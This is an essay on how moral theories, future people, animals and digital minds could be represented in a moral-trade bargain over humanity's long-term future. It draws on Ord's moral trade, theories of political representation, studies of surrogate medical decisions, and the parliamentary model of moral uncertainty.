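# Representing moral views, future people and non-human beings in a bargain over the future

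## The bargain and the parties who cannot attend it

Moral trade is an exchange that people with different moral views accept because each thinks it makes the world better by their own view. Some philosophers have suggested that humanity could settle much of its long-term future this way, with holders of rival views bargaining over how to use the resources of space and what kinds of lives to create there. Such a bargain would affect many parties who could not take part in it. These include people not yet born, animals, and digital minds, which would run on computer hardware and might have interests of their own. They also include moral theories that no living person fully holds but that might be right. To get anything out of the bargain, these parties would need a delegate to negotiate or vote in their place. The delegate could be a person, a committee or an AI system, and it could badly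 misrepresent its party.

### A trade between two friends

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of the suffering in the meat industry, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to such charities and eats meat most of the time, mainly because it is convenient. He is a contractualist, someone who derives morality from what people could reasonably agree to, and he thinks that animals do not matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will stop eating meat. Paul would never have given up meat for the animals' sake, but he thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the small sacrifice. Victoria would not have given 1 per cent for poverty alone, but the deal roughly doubles what she does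 for animals. Either can end the deal at any time.

Ord defines moral trade as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". This includes his example of Victoria paying a stranger to give up meat, even if the stranger gains only money. He reserves the term "pure moral trade" for exchanges that both sides regard as morally better, which is the kind that matters for a bargain over the future. Even opponents can make a pure moral trade. In another of his examples, Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Both would rather have $2,000 go to Oxfam than have their donations cancel out, so they each give their $1,000 to Oxfam.

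The cancelled donations are the disagreement point, bargaining theorists' term for what each party gets if there is no deal. Ord plots every available option on a graph using two scores, one for how good it is by each person's moral view. One of these options is the default. If it scores (d₁, d₂), both people have reason to accept an option that scores (c₁, c₂) only when c₁ is above d₁ and c₂ is above d₂. Sometimes no option meets this condition. For example, two people might each prefer working alone on their own project to joining the other's, though a joint effort would achieve more. They can then try to construct an option that both have reason to accept, by tossing a coin for whose project they join or by adding a side payment.

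This picture depends on what the default really is, which is partly why Ord thinks trust is the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs factual trust that Paul is not secretly eating burgers, and receipts, penalties and money held in escrow can help with that. She also needs counterfactual trust that Paul would not have become a vegetarian that year anyway, because if he would have, she is paying for nothing. Contract law cannot help with this, and Paul himself may not know what he would have done.

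Ord concedes that a successful trade could make things worse by the moral views of people outside it. If moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks, the trade could also make things worse by the correct view, which might be one that nobody holds. He considers both outcomes unlikely. He expects that outsiders will seldom lose on balance if people of all views trade enough, and that human moral views probably cluster near the truth. But widespread trading doesn't help a view that has no one to trade for it. Even in the small case, the animals had no say in whether one new vegetarian was the right thing to ask for in return for 1 per cent of Victoria's income.

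### Dividing the galaxies

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill apply moral trade to the whole reachable universe. They assume that the best futures are a narrow target, meaning that a future could be wonderful by present standards and still fall far short of what was possible. They doubt that most people will come to share the right moral view and act on it, even with much better tools for reflection, since reflection leaves many choices open. So they put more hope in a minority who might reach the right view and want to use most of their resources to promote it. They ask how much this minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million (around 8,000 at today's population), could achieve by trading with everyone else.

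In the essay's main example, most people hold fairly ordinary moral views and would be content with a common-sense utopia, a society like ours without its most glaring flaws and with plenty of the things people now want. A smaller group holds total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing. The majority builds its utopia in the Milky Way, while the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies and builds a total utilitarian one. Each group gets nearly the best future it could have had by its own view.

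Both groups can do so well because they value resources so differently. One galaxy is enough for nearly everything the majority wants, so it loses almost nothing by giving up the others. For a total utilitarian, twice the resources can mean twice the value, and their location hardly matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a multi-millionaire who longs to own every known Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. Although he controls only a tiny share of the world's wealth, he can get most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

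People can also trade on differences other than location. Some might want resources soon while others are happy to wait, and some might accept risks that others would make concessions to avoid. People with different values can even share the same resources. Those who value only bliss and those who value mainly wisdom might agree to create a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, and each side might get far more from it than from using half the resources separately.

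In a note in *Better Futures*, the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill (2025) says that he and Moorhouse mostly have in mind bargaining that happens before people have settled much of space. The parties would be trading claims on resources in galaxies that nobody has yet reached, so nearly everyone who will ever live there would be missing from the talks.

### How advanced AI might help

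People make few moral trades today, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could remove some of the reasons. One is lack of trust, which they expect "iron-clad contracts" to overcome. MacAskill suggests that two countries might make such a contract by training an AI system to understand a treaty and to have the goal of enforcing it. Each country would then verify that the other's military and law-enforcement machines were built to obey the treaty. They would store copies of the original system in several places so that they could check whether later versions had drifted from it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given future advances in reading an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Such a contract would solve Ord's problem of factual trust but would not by itself solve the problem of counterfactual trust,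 because forcing the other side to keep its word doesn't show what it would have done without the deal.

The other obstacle is the effort of finding and negotiating deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this effort to become tiny compared with the gains, because "an enormous number of superintelligence delegates" would have abundant time to look for deals that benefit every side. This leaves open who would instruct the delegates and how anyone would know whether they had understood their instructions. An adult human with settled opinions can answer both questions for their own delegate, but neither answer is obvious for an absent party.

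Some bargains offer little even with perfect delegates. Two groups that each want as many resources as possible for their own very specific use may gain nothing by cooperating. Similar values can leave less room for trade. For example, people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about which deity to worship have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* offers a partial solution, in which everyone funds a good they all value instead of the goods that each values alone. Threats could also destroy much of a bargain's value, and a majority could ban what a minority cares about. People also cannot trade on behalf of a view that is not represented among the powerful, and Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* warns that a concentration of power would probably leave fewer value systems among those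 who shape the future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill still consider compromise between partly converging views the most likely route to a mostly great future, if the target is as narrow as they think. MacAskill used to put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, but after working through the arguments in the essay he puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

### Groups that cannot speak for themselves

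Moorhouse and MacAskill raise a further difficulty before they discuss trade, when they ask whether past moral progress gives grounds for expecting more. Societies moved away from cruelty and discrimination against many groups in large part because those groups advocated for themselves by arguing, protesting, going on strike and building movements. Chickens can't do this. People slaughter some 200 million of them a day, which looks like a moral catastrophe if chickens feel pain and fear, as they seem to. People who don't exist can't complain that nobody created them. Engineers may one day design digital minds that never complain, and that even enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them.

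Moorhouse and MacAskill use these cases to argue against counting on progress to continue by itself. The cases also bear on trade, because a negotiator can only press claims that somebody has put to them. As a remedy, the essay suggests that even if most people care little about digital beings, a minority who do care could bargain with the majority for better treatment, provided the improvements take few resources. The minority would play Victoria's role on a much larger scale, which might do a great deal of good. But the welfare of every digital being would then depend on whether the minority had correctly understood what was good for them. If it hadn't, it could negotiate successfully and have the contract fully enforced, yet still secure the wrong treatment.

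So an absent party could receive a generous share of the future and still do badly because it was poorly represented. Its delegate might have misunderstood it, or quietly used the share for something the delegate preferred.

### Four kinds of absent party

A moral theory has content but no interests of its own. A delegate can use total utilitarianism to work out that one future is better than another, but nothing can go well or badly for the theory itself. The people with a stake are those who think it might be true. Philosophers describe such partial belief as credence, a number from 0 to 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.3 in total utilitarianism, 0.5 in some form of contractualism, and the rest spread over views they find less likely. A theory can therefore have some support from millions of people but no wholehearted adherent to represent it in the bargain. Its disagreement point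 is also unclear. Ord notes that when the rival views are held by one uncertain person, nothing corresponds to the default that two traders would fall back on if they failed to agree.

**Future people** will have interests as real as anyone's, but nobody can say who they will be, because that depends partly on the bargain. A common-sense utopia and a total utilitarian one would contain different individuals, in different numbers, living different sorts of lives. A delegate for the future inhabitants of some galaxy can't first find out who they are and then ask what terms would suit them, because different terms would produce different inhabitants. Many views in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures with different people in them, also hold that it is good to create happy lives. On those views, a bargain can go wrong by failing to create happy people, who would then never exist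 to object.

Unlike future people, many animals exist now, and researchers can observe what they avoid and seek out. A hen can show that she dislikes a cage, but she can't speak, so she can't choose a negotiator or say whether she would accept a slightly larger cage in return for some other improvement. Under Paul's contractualism, she has no claim at all, and her interests count only because somebody else in the bargain cares about her.

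Digital minds may be able to speak for themselves, but their makers will have shaped what they say, and possibly what they want. MacAskill expects that most of the beings people create after human-level AI arrives will be AIs, and that their designers will be able to choose their preferences. He points out that a dictator could then design citizens who sincerely endorse the regime, and would have no need to watch them. If he is right, a digital mind's cheerful consent to a deal is weak evidence that the deal is good for it. Still, ignoring what it says would be a strange way to represent it.

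One party can fit several of these descriptions. A digital mind that nobody has built yet, if it is a person, is also a future person, and its delegate faces both problems.

Victoria and Paul could correct mistakes about each other, because he would have told her if she had offered the wrong thing and could have walked away if the deal had disappointed him. An absent party can't negotiate, appoint a negotiator or object to the one it gets. For absent parties, the contracts that make the galaxies deal attractive are also a risk, because an agreement that binds indefinitely preserves any error in how the delegates understood them.

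If everyone agreed that the future inhabitants of a distant galaxy should have a delegate, the parties would still have to decide who should speak for them and what brief, or statement of their values and priorities, the delegate should work from. The parties would also need a way to notice mistakes, since the people best placed to point them out will be born, if they are born at all, long after the contract takes effect.

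## What it means to represent someone who can neither appoint nor correct you

Voters choose a member of parliament, complain to her when she disappoints them, and can vote her out at the next election. Most theories of representation developed from cases like this, so they rely on abilities that a hen or an unborn person doesn't have.

The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Representing people, in her simplest phrase, means making them "present again". She separated several meanings of the word. Authorisation is the process by which a representative gets the job, such as an election. Accountability is the power of the represented to punish a representative who ignores their wishes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, neither shows how well a representative behaves. A politician could win a fair election,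 do nothing useful in office, and lose the next one. Pitkin therefore cared most about what representatives do, and defined representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them".

The second half of that definition doesn't require people to have formed any wish about the matter. But Pitkin assumed that they are capable of action and judgement, and that they don't object to what the representative does in their name. Their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", so that if they did speak up, the representative would have to take notice.

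### Instructions or judgement

People sometimes want things that are bad for them, and then a representative can't both follow their wishes and serve their interests. An instructed delegate follows their wishes, while a trustee decides what would be best and does it. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gives up his own judgement for their opinion betrays them. Pitkin thought each side was partly right, because representatives who merely relay messages aren't really acting, and those who persistently defy the people they represent aren't acting for them.

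Absent parties can't issue instructions. If a committee writes a brief for the hens and forbids their negotiator to depart from it, the negotiator is obeying the committee, and the committee is the trustee. Somebody has to judge what hens need, either before the talks or during them. Outsiders can at least read a strict brief in advance and check the negotiator's conduct against it. But a strict brief works badly when something unexpected comes up. If it mentions only floor space, and the other side offers access to a meadow in exchange for slightly less floor space, the negotiator has to refuse.

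According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist Andrew Rehfeld thinks the old distinction between delegates and trustees combines three separate questions: whose good the representative pursues, whose judgement the representative relies on, and how much the threat of punishment matters to the representative. The hens' trustee would rely on her own judgement, as Burke wanted. But Burke thought a trustee should serve the whole nation, and he denied that Parliament was a congress of ambassadors from hostile interests. In a bargain over the future, the hens' trustee would be such an ambassador, and the hens could never recall her.

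### Speaking for others as a claim

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that Pitkin took the represented too much for granted. Both instructed delegates and trustees seem to need a party with definite interests that somebody can find out. Saward thinks representatives partly create the picture of the people they speak for, and he treats representation as a claim that an audience may accept or reject. In his five-part scheme, a maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object, which is related to a referent.

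In the hens' case, the maker might be a welfare charity, the subject its negotiator, and the referent the actual birds. The object is the charity's portrayal of them, perhaps as animals who above all want room to scratch and perch. The audience is everyone else at the table. Saward insists that the object differs from the referent, just as a Rembrandt self-portrait is not Rembrandt. The audience could find the portrayal convincing even if it left out something that matters a great deal to a hen.

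Human constituents can challenge the way a representative portrays them. Saward calls this "reading back" and gives the example "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the British election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration, and many voters didn't accept that portrayal. A claim can also silence people by making it seem that someone is already speaking for them. In *What's going on in representation*, a piece for the website openDemocracy, Saward suggests asking whether the people a claim describes have a chance to make counter-claims about themselves. Hens have no such chance, so only the other bargainers can reject the charity's portrayal of them, and some of those bargainers would save money if hens turned out to need very little.

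Saward mainly intends his account to describe how politics works, and it describes the representation of absent parties well. Wendy Salkin, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia also discusses, similarly argues that informal representatives acquire their status when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even if they don't know it or don't want it. She adds that this isn't authorisation. It explains how a charity gains influence on behalf of hens, but not whether the charity serves them. *Representation as claims-making* (2010) makes a related objection to Saward, that an account built on performance risks neglecting responsiveness in Pitkin's sense. An absent party needs responsiveness more than most, because it has no other protection against a well-meaning representative who is persuasive but mistaken.

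### Where the ordinary conditions fail

A moral theory such as total utilitarianism, a person born in 2300, a hen and a digital mind can't authorise a delegate in the way that voters do. A theory can't grant anyone power. The person born in 2300 could at most approve of the choice long after the talks had ended, and the hen can't approve of it at all. The digital mind might sign a form appointing its negotiator, but its maker might have built it to sign. O'Neill's *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world* (2001) describes authorisation and accountability as necessarily absent for future generations and nonhumans, which means that no improvement in procedure will supply them.

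Careful selection may be the best replacement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account, Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between controlling representatives with sanctions and choosing ones who already want what their constituents want. When the second is possible, she thinks it makes more sense to work on choosing well than on watching and punishing. This suits absent parties because they don't have to do anything after the choice. Someone convinced or nearly convinced of utilitarianism could speak for it, and someone who has spent years studying hens and is fond of them could speak for the hens. But Mansbridge has the constituents choose, whereas in the bargain the other parties would probably choose, and they have a motive to pick somebody agreeable.

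Accountability fares slightly better, because it can also mean explaining what you did and why, without any punishment. The explanation can go one way, as in Mansbridge's example of a published US Supreme Court opinion. A delegate for people born in 2300 could publish her reasons for them to read, though they would read them too late to change anything. In the two-way version, both sides ask questions and check that their aims still match, which only the digital mind could do. For the others, someone else would have to ask the questions. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list several kinds of accountability that don't depend on the represented, including supervision by another organisation and review by peers. For example, a second group of hen experts could audit the first. This would catch carelessness and some bias, but not an error that all the experts shared.

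Pitkin's requirement that representatives act in someone's interest makes sense for the person, the hen, and the digital mind if it has experiences or aims of its own. It doesn't make literal sense for the theory, which has no interests. Feinberg's *The Rights of Animals and Future Generations* similarly argues that we may have reasons to treat a rock carefully, but the rock can't claim good treatment.

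Burke's politics offer an odd precedent for representing a moral theory that nobody fully holds. He thought that Parliament represented interests, which Pitkin calls "unattached" because they didn't belong to particular people. The agricultural interest, for example, was distinct from the interest of farmers. Birmingham elected no members, but Burke held that Bristol's members virtually represented it because both cities shared in the trading interest. A delegate could speak for total utilitarianism much as a member from Bristol spoke for trade. John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer have made a similar proposal for international bodies, whose deliberations they think are more accurately described as representing discourses, meaning shared sets of concepts and assumptions, than individuals. But Birmingham's traders had some protection because Bristol's voters had a similar stake and could dismiss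 a bad member. A theory that nobody fully holds has no voters with a similar stake who could dismiss a bad delegate.

A moral theory can't object to what its delegate says, but outsiders can check the delegate's statements against the theory where its content is clear. They can't check the hen's delegate this way. If the delegate for total utilitarianism accepts a future with less total wellbeing and gets nothing in return, anyone who understands the theory can point out the mistake.

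The person born in 2300 fits Pitkin's formula about potential wishes well, since she will have wishes and will be able to judge what people did in her name. Her delegate, however, can't know what those wishes are. A hen can resist being caged, but it can't object to a contract about cages. The digital mind can object in plain language, but its objections may reflect preferences that its designers gave it. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* raises a similar problem about human voters. If politicians shape what their voters want, the voters' preferences are no longer an independent test of how well the politicians did.

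### Deciding for a patient who can't answer

Medicine already faces some of these problems. When a patient is unconscious or severely demented and has left no clear directions, doctors turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative or someone the patient named in advance. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what would be good for the patient, whatever the patient would have chosen. The two standards can conflict sharply. If a Jehovah's Witness would have refused a life-saving blood transfusion, a surrogate who used substituted judgement would refuse it for her, even if receiving it would be in her best interests.

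*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviews 16 studies of how well people predict the medical treatment that someone they know would want. The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and used 151 hypothetical cases. In one case, patients imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake, and said whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped. The surrogates separately predicted the patients' answers. Across 19,526 paired responses, the surrogates were right 68 per cent of the time.

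The review also found no difference between surrogates whom patients had chosen and relatives who had the role by default in how accurately they judged what the patient wanted. Nor did it find that discussing treatment beforehand improved accuracy. Choosing a surrogate is medicine's version of authorisation, and discussing treatment is its version of a brief.

Later studies mostly find similar accuracy, but it is less clear whether talking beforehand helps. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), a review of studies about people imagining or facing cognitive decline, the median rate of agreement was 71 per cent, and the middle half of the results fell between 64 and 75 per cent. One of the reviewed studies, with 50 pairs, linked earlier discussion to a sizeable gain in accuracy. In another, surrogates were more accurate after listening to patients talk about their own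 values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, cites evidence that such conversations mainly make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

Even 70 per cent may be flattering, since it depends on how predictable the answers are. The stroke study *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* asked 200 pairs whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96 per cent of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so somebody who had never met them could have answered "yes" every time and scored 97.5 per cent. The kappa statistic allows for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

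κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. On a question about joining a certain kind of clinical trial, where patients were more divided, kappa was −0.02. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers as the 2006 review, similarly found that a crude rule drawn from surveys of the public predicted patients' choices as well as surrogates did in the same scenarios.

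These studies are limited because researchers cannot find out what incapacitated patients want. They instead compared predictions with answers that healthy or at least competent people gave about imaginary situations. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real cases, under stress and grief. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014) criticizes the whole line of research, comparing it to *The Newlywed Game*, an American television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that counting correct guesses does not show how surrogates actually decide.

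Many surrogates do seem to decide on grounds other than the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78 per cent of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they wouldn't use a tool for predicting the patient's wishes, because they went by best interests. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* concludes that surrogates believe in respecting their partner's wishes but can't entirely put their own aside. It also suggests that some errors come from differing attitudes to risk. That would matter in a bargain, where a cautious delegate might accept a safe offer that the party itself would have risked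 losing to seek a better one.

The two standards suit different absent parties. Substituted judgement suits a moral theory, because a delegate can ask what the theory recommends, but a theory has no interests to serve. The best-interests standard suits the hen better. She has never had a view about contracts, so a delegate asking what she would have agreed to must imagine a hen who understands them, and most of the answer would come from what the delegate imagined. A delegate for the person born in 2300 could try either standard. For the digital mind, substituted judgement risks handing the decision back to its designer, and the best-interests standard requires somebody to know what is good for a kind of being that may have no precedent. The best-interests standard always leaves room for the delegate's own theory of what makes a life go well, so even a well-meaning trustee can end up pursuing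 her own values.

The medical surrogates had often known the patient for decades, and researchers could compare their predictions with the patient's own answers. We can't ask people born in 2300 what they want, so a delegate who was wrong about them a third of the time would look much like one who was always right.

### A seat of one's own, or a friend at the table

Animals could also affect the bargain without a delegate, because some of the humans in it care about them, but they would not then be parties themselves. The philosopher Tom Regan attacks this arrangement as a general account of morality in *The Case for Animal Rights* (republished in 2025). He says it implies that a neighbour who kicks your dog wrongs you by damaging your property, but wrongs the dog no more than he would wrong a car by smashing its windshield. Regan adds, in a discussion of contract theories reproduced in The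 Animals Voice's *Animal Nations*, that young children can't sign a contract either, and that these theories protect them only because of the "sentimental interests" of others, usually their parents.

Giving animals both a seat and the support of their human friends can count their welfare twice. Suppose that Victoria and Paul, the vegetarian and her meat-eating friend from Ord's example, own a vegetable field and are considering turning it into a run for hens. The run would be worth 6 to the hens, while Victoria would lose 2 and Paul 5 from having fewer vegetables. Assume that these numbers are comparable and that the plan goes ahead if the total is above zero. Counting everyone's welfare once gives −1, so the plan fails. But Victoria cares about the hens' welfare as much as her own, and including it raises her score from −2 to +4. If the hens also have a seat, their 6 is counted again,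 the total becomes +5, and the plan goes ahead.

| Arrangement | Hens' delegate | Victoria | Paul | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hens have a seat, and Victoria scores only her own interests | +6 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| Hens have no seat, and Victoria includes them | none | +4 | −5 | −1 |
| Hens have a seat, and Victoria includes them | +6 | +4 | −5 | +5 |

With both, the same 6 units of benefit enter the total twice, and a plan that costs more than it is worth goes ahead.

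Leaving the hens without a seat avoids this only because exactly one person, Victoria, cares about them, and she cares about them exactly as much as she cares about herself. Their benefit would count twice if a second person just like Victoria owned part of the field, and it wouldn't count at all if Victoria moved away. The result also depends on how much influence Victoria has. Suppose the run would cost Paul only 3, so that it is worth building when everyone counts once. Without a seat for the hens, the total is +4 − 3 = +1, and the plan goes ahead. But if Victoria's vote has only half the weight of Paul's, the total becomes +2 − 3 = −1, and the run isn't built, even though the hens would benefit from it just as much.

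That dependence is the main reason to give animals a seat. People love dogs more than hens, but nobody thinks this makes a hen's pain matter less to the hen. Barry's *Why Not Noah's Ark?* imagines negotiators who don't know which species they belong to. He admits it is hard to say what rules they would choose, but he thinks this is a real difficulty for anybody who wants to weigh human and animal interests on the same scale. A separate seat forces the parties to face that difficulty, instead of letting the weight of a hen's interests depend on how many people care about her and how rich they are.

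The opposite case starts from the fact that hens can neither authorise a representative nor hold one to account. Victoria can speak with full authority for her own concern about hens and dismiss a negotiator who misrepresents it, but no one has the same standing to speak for the hens themselves. Giving out seats also requires deciding who gets one, and Feinberg's list of puzzling cases runs from individual animals to whole species and plants. If animals are represented through the people who care about them, the bargain can begin without settling this, though those people would still have to find out what hens need.

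One fix is to give the hens a seat and tell Victoria to leave them out of her score. This works in a vote over everyone's personal interests, but it works badly in a bargain between moral views. Most of a moral view is concern for others, and a total utilitarian who had to ignore every being with its own seat would have almost nothing left to care about. The problem is smaller if the bargain divides up resources. Victoria can then spend part of her own share on the hens after they have received theirs, and this doesn't count them twice because she gives up resources she could have used for something else.

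Moral theories can also be counted twice. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 in total utilitarianism and gives it that much weight in her own vote. A separate seat for the theory, based partly on her credence, would count her support again.

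## The moral parliament: seats, negotiation and votes for moral theories

A moral theory can have delegates even if nobody fully believes it, as long as somebody thinks it might be true. In the blog post *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) described how this could work for one person. Suppose you can't decide between several moral theories, and you give each a probability. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and you do whatever they decide.

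Bostrom imagines a person who gives 10 per cent probability to total utilitarianism and 90 per cent to moral egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests. The egoists would win most votes, but the utilitarians could concede nearly everything in return for the few things that matter most to them. This person might therefore donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise live completely selfishly.

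Bostrom called the parliament "a kind of metaphor". He and Toby Ord, who was working on it with him, didn't think it was literally correct, and Bostrom admitted that it left some things undetermined. The philosopher Hilary Greaves later pointed out two of them in a set of slides, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*: how the delegates are supposed to bargain and how they are supposed to vote.

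### Seats, bargaining and a lottery

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, proposed giving moral theories delegates in an imagined parliament. In the simplest version, a theory gets one delegate for each percentage point of credence, which makes 100 delegates in total. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, suggest new options, or agree to support a compromise. Then each delegate casts one vote on each motion.

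Newberry and Ord prefer to count these votes by proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Under ordinary voting, a theory with 51 of 100 delegates could win every time and ignore the other 49. Proportional chances voting gives those 49 a 49 per cent chance of getting their way, so the majority has a reason to offer them something.

A lottery will sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Newberry and Ord avoid this by having the option with the most votes win, while the imaginary delegates believe that a lottery will decide.

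### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the model on a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams, and lentil curry. She divides her credence between four views. Three are forms of utilitarianism. Human Welfare counts only people, Vertebrate Welfare also counts animals such as pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare counts clams as well. The fourth, No Pork, is a rule-based view that forbids eating pork. Kira would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. Each utilitarian view permits only the dish that produces the most of the welfare it counts.

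| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permitted | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | forbidden | permitted | forbidden | permitted |
| Lentil curry | forbidden | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

If Kira follows her favourite theory, she orders the pie, because she has more credence in Human Welfare than in any other view. She does so even though she is 60 per cent sure that Human Welfare is wrong.

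She could instead choose the option most likely to be permissible. The pie has a 40 per cent chance of being permissible, the linguine 30 + 20 = 50 per cent, and the curry 10 + 20 = 30 per cent, so she orders the linguine. But this rule doesn't account for how much is at stake. The curry is impermissible under Human Welfare only because Kira would enjoy it a little less, while the linguine is impermissible under Animal Welfare because of the harm to the clams.

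Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option. For each dish, Kira multiplies its score under each theory by her credence in that theory, then adds up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend a form of this rule as their default in *Moral Uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord's example doesn't include scores, so the ones below are invented. The best dish by each theory's standards scores zero.

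| | Human Welfare (×0.4) | Vertebrate Welfare (×0.3) | Animal Welfare (×0.1) | No Pork (×0.2) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | −50 | −50 | −100 | −40 |
| Linguine with clams | −1 | 0 | −50 | 0 | −5.4 |
| Lentil curry | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1.1 |

The curry wins, a result Newberry and Ord also find plausible. But it wins only because Animal Welfare's score counts harm to clams so heavily. If Animal Welfare scored the linguine at −6 instead of −50, the linguine's total would be −1.0 and Kira would order it instead.

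In the parliament, the four views have 40, 30, 10 and 20 delegates. Without deals, the pie would get 40 votes and so a 40 per cent chance of winning, which the other 60 delegates would want to reduce. The Animal Welfare delegates would also try to persuade others not to vote for the linguine. Few delegates rank the curry first, but nobody strongly objects to it. Newberry and Ord conclude that the parliament would most plausibly recommend the curry.

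They don't say what the Human Welfare delegates would get in return, and the other delegates have nothing to offer them if the deal covers only dinner. The curry is the worst of the three dishes by Human Welfare's standards, so its delegates would prefer the lottery to a guaranteed curry. The deal therefore has to include something else. For example, the No Pork delegates might have no opinion about which charity Kira should support, and could vote with Human Welfare on that in return for votes against the pie. Or somebody could propose a tastier vegetarian dish.

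Even then, the Human Welfare and Vertebrate Welfare delegates would both prefer to settle on the linguine, and only 10 delegates have a strong reason to push them further. Those 10 might succeed, since the others would have to give up only a little of Kira's pleasure. The curry is a reasonable guess, but the outcome depends on what else is on the agenda.

### What the parliament is supposed to gain

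One flaw in following your favourite theory is that your choice can depend on how finely you divide the theories. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that some form of utilitarianism is true and give the other 10 per cent to egoism. If you divide utilitarianism into ten equally likely versions, each gets 9 per cent, and egoism becomes your favourite theory. You might then do something that you are 90 per cent sure is wrong. The division makes little difference in the parliament, because ninety utilitarian delegates who agree on an issue will vote the same way whether they belong to one party or ten.

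The parliament also doesn't need a common scale for different theories. Bostrom gives the example of an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2, as creating a person who is happy but less happy than everyone else might. Somebody unsure whether total or average happiness matters has no obvious way to weigh the 5 against the 2. Kira's second table has the same problem, though its numbers obscure it, because nothing in the theories shows that breaking a rule against pork is 50 times as bad as eating a duller meal. In the parliament, each theory's delegates only have to decide which votes matter most to them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) calls this principle "Proportional Say", meaning that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of the numbers it uses.

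The parliament protects against fanaticism, in which a theory you almost certainly reject controls what you do because the stakes would be enormous if it were true. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Suppose your credence in it is only 0.001, and a long summer drive would kill 5,000 insects. The expected harm would be 0.001 × 5,000 = 5, as bad as killing five people, so by this reasoning you should probably stay at home. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) also objects that a few unlikely theories could completely determine an agent's behaviour in this way. In a parliament of 1,000, the insect theory would have one delegate. She could trade away her votes on all other issues to discourage driving, but she couldn't get more votes by claiming that driving was even worse.

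This protection has a drawback, because a theory's delegates can use their votes where they think the stakes are highest only if they have votes on other issues to give up. Greaves considers someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than not eating it, but 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably rule out eating meat. But if meat is the only question before the parliament, the 10 per cent of delegates who oppose eating it have nothing to trade, and eating meat gets 90 per cent of the votes.

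Newberry and Ord also expect the parliament to be better at finding compromises. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in contractualism, and that the two theories' scores are comparable. Option A scores 10 by utilitarian standards and 1 by contractualist ones. Option B scores 1 and 10. Option C is a compromise that scores 6 by both. The expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3, which beats C's 6. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness recommends C only if the credence in utilitarianism is between about 0.44 and 0.56.

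The parliament has 70 utilitarians and 30 contractualists. If 30 delegates from each side agree to vote for C, C gets 60 votes and A gets 40. The deal improves the average result for both sides, from 7.3 to 7.6 by utilitarian standards and from 3.7 to 4.0 by contractualist ones.

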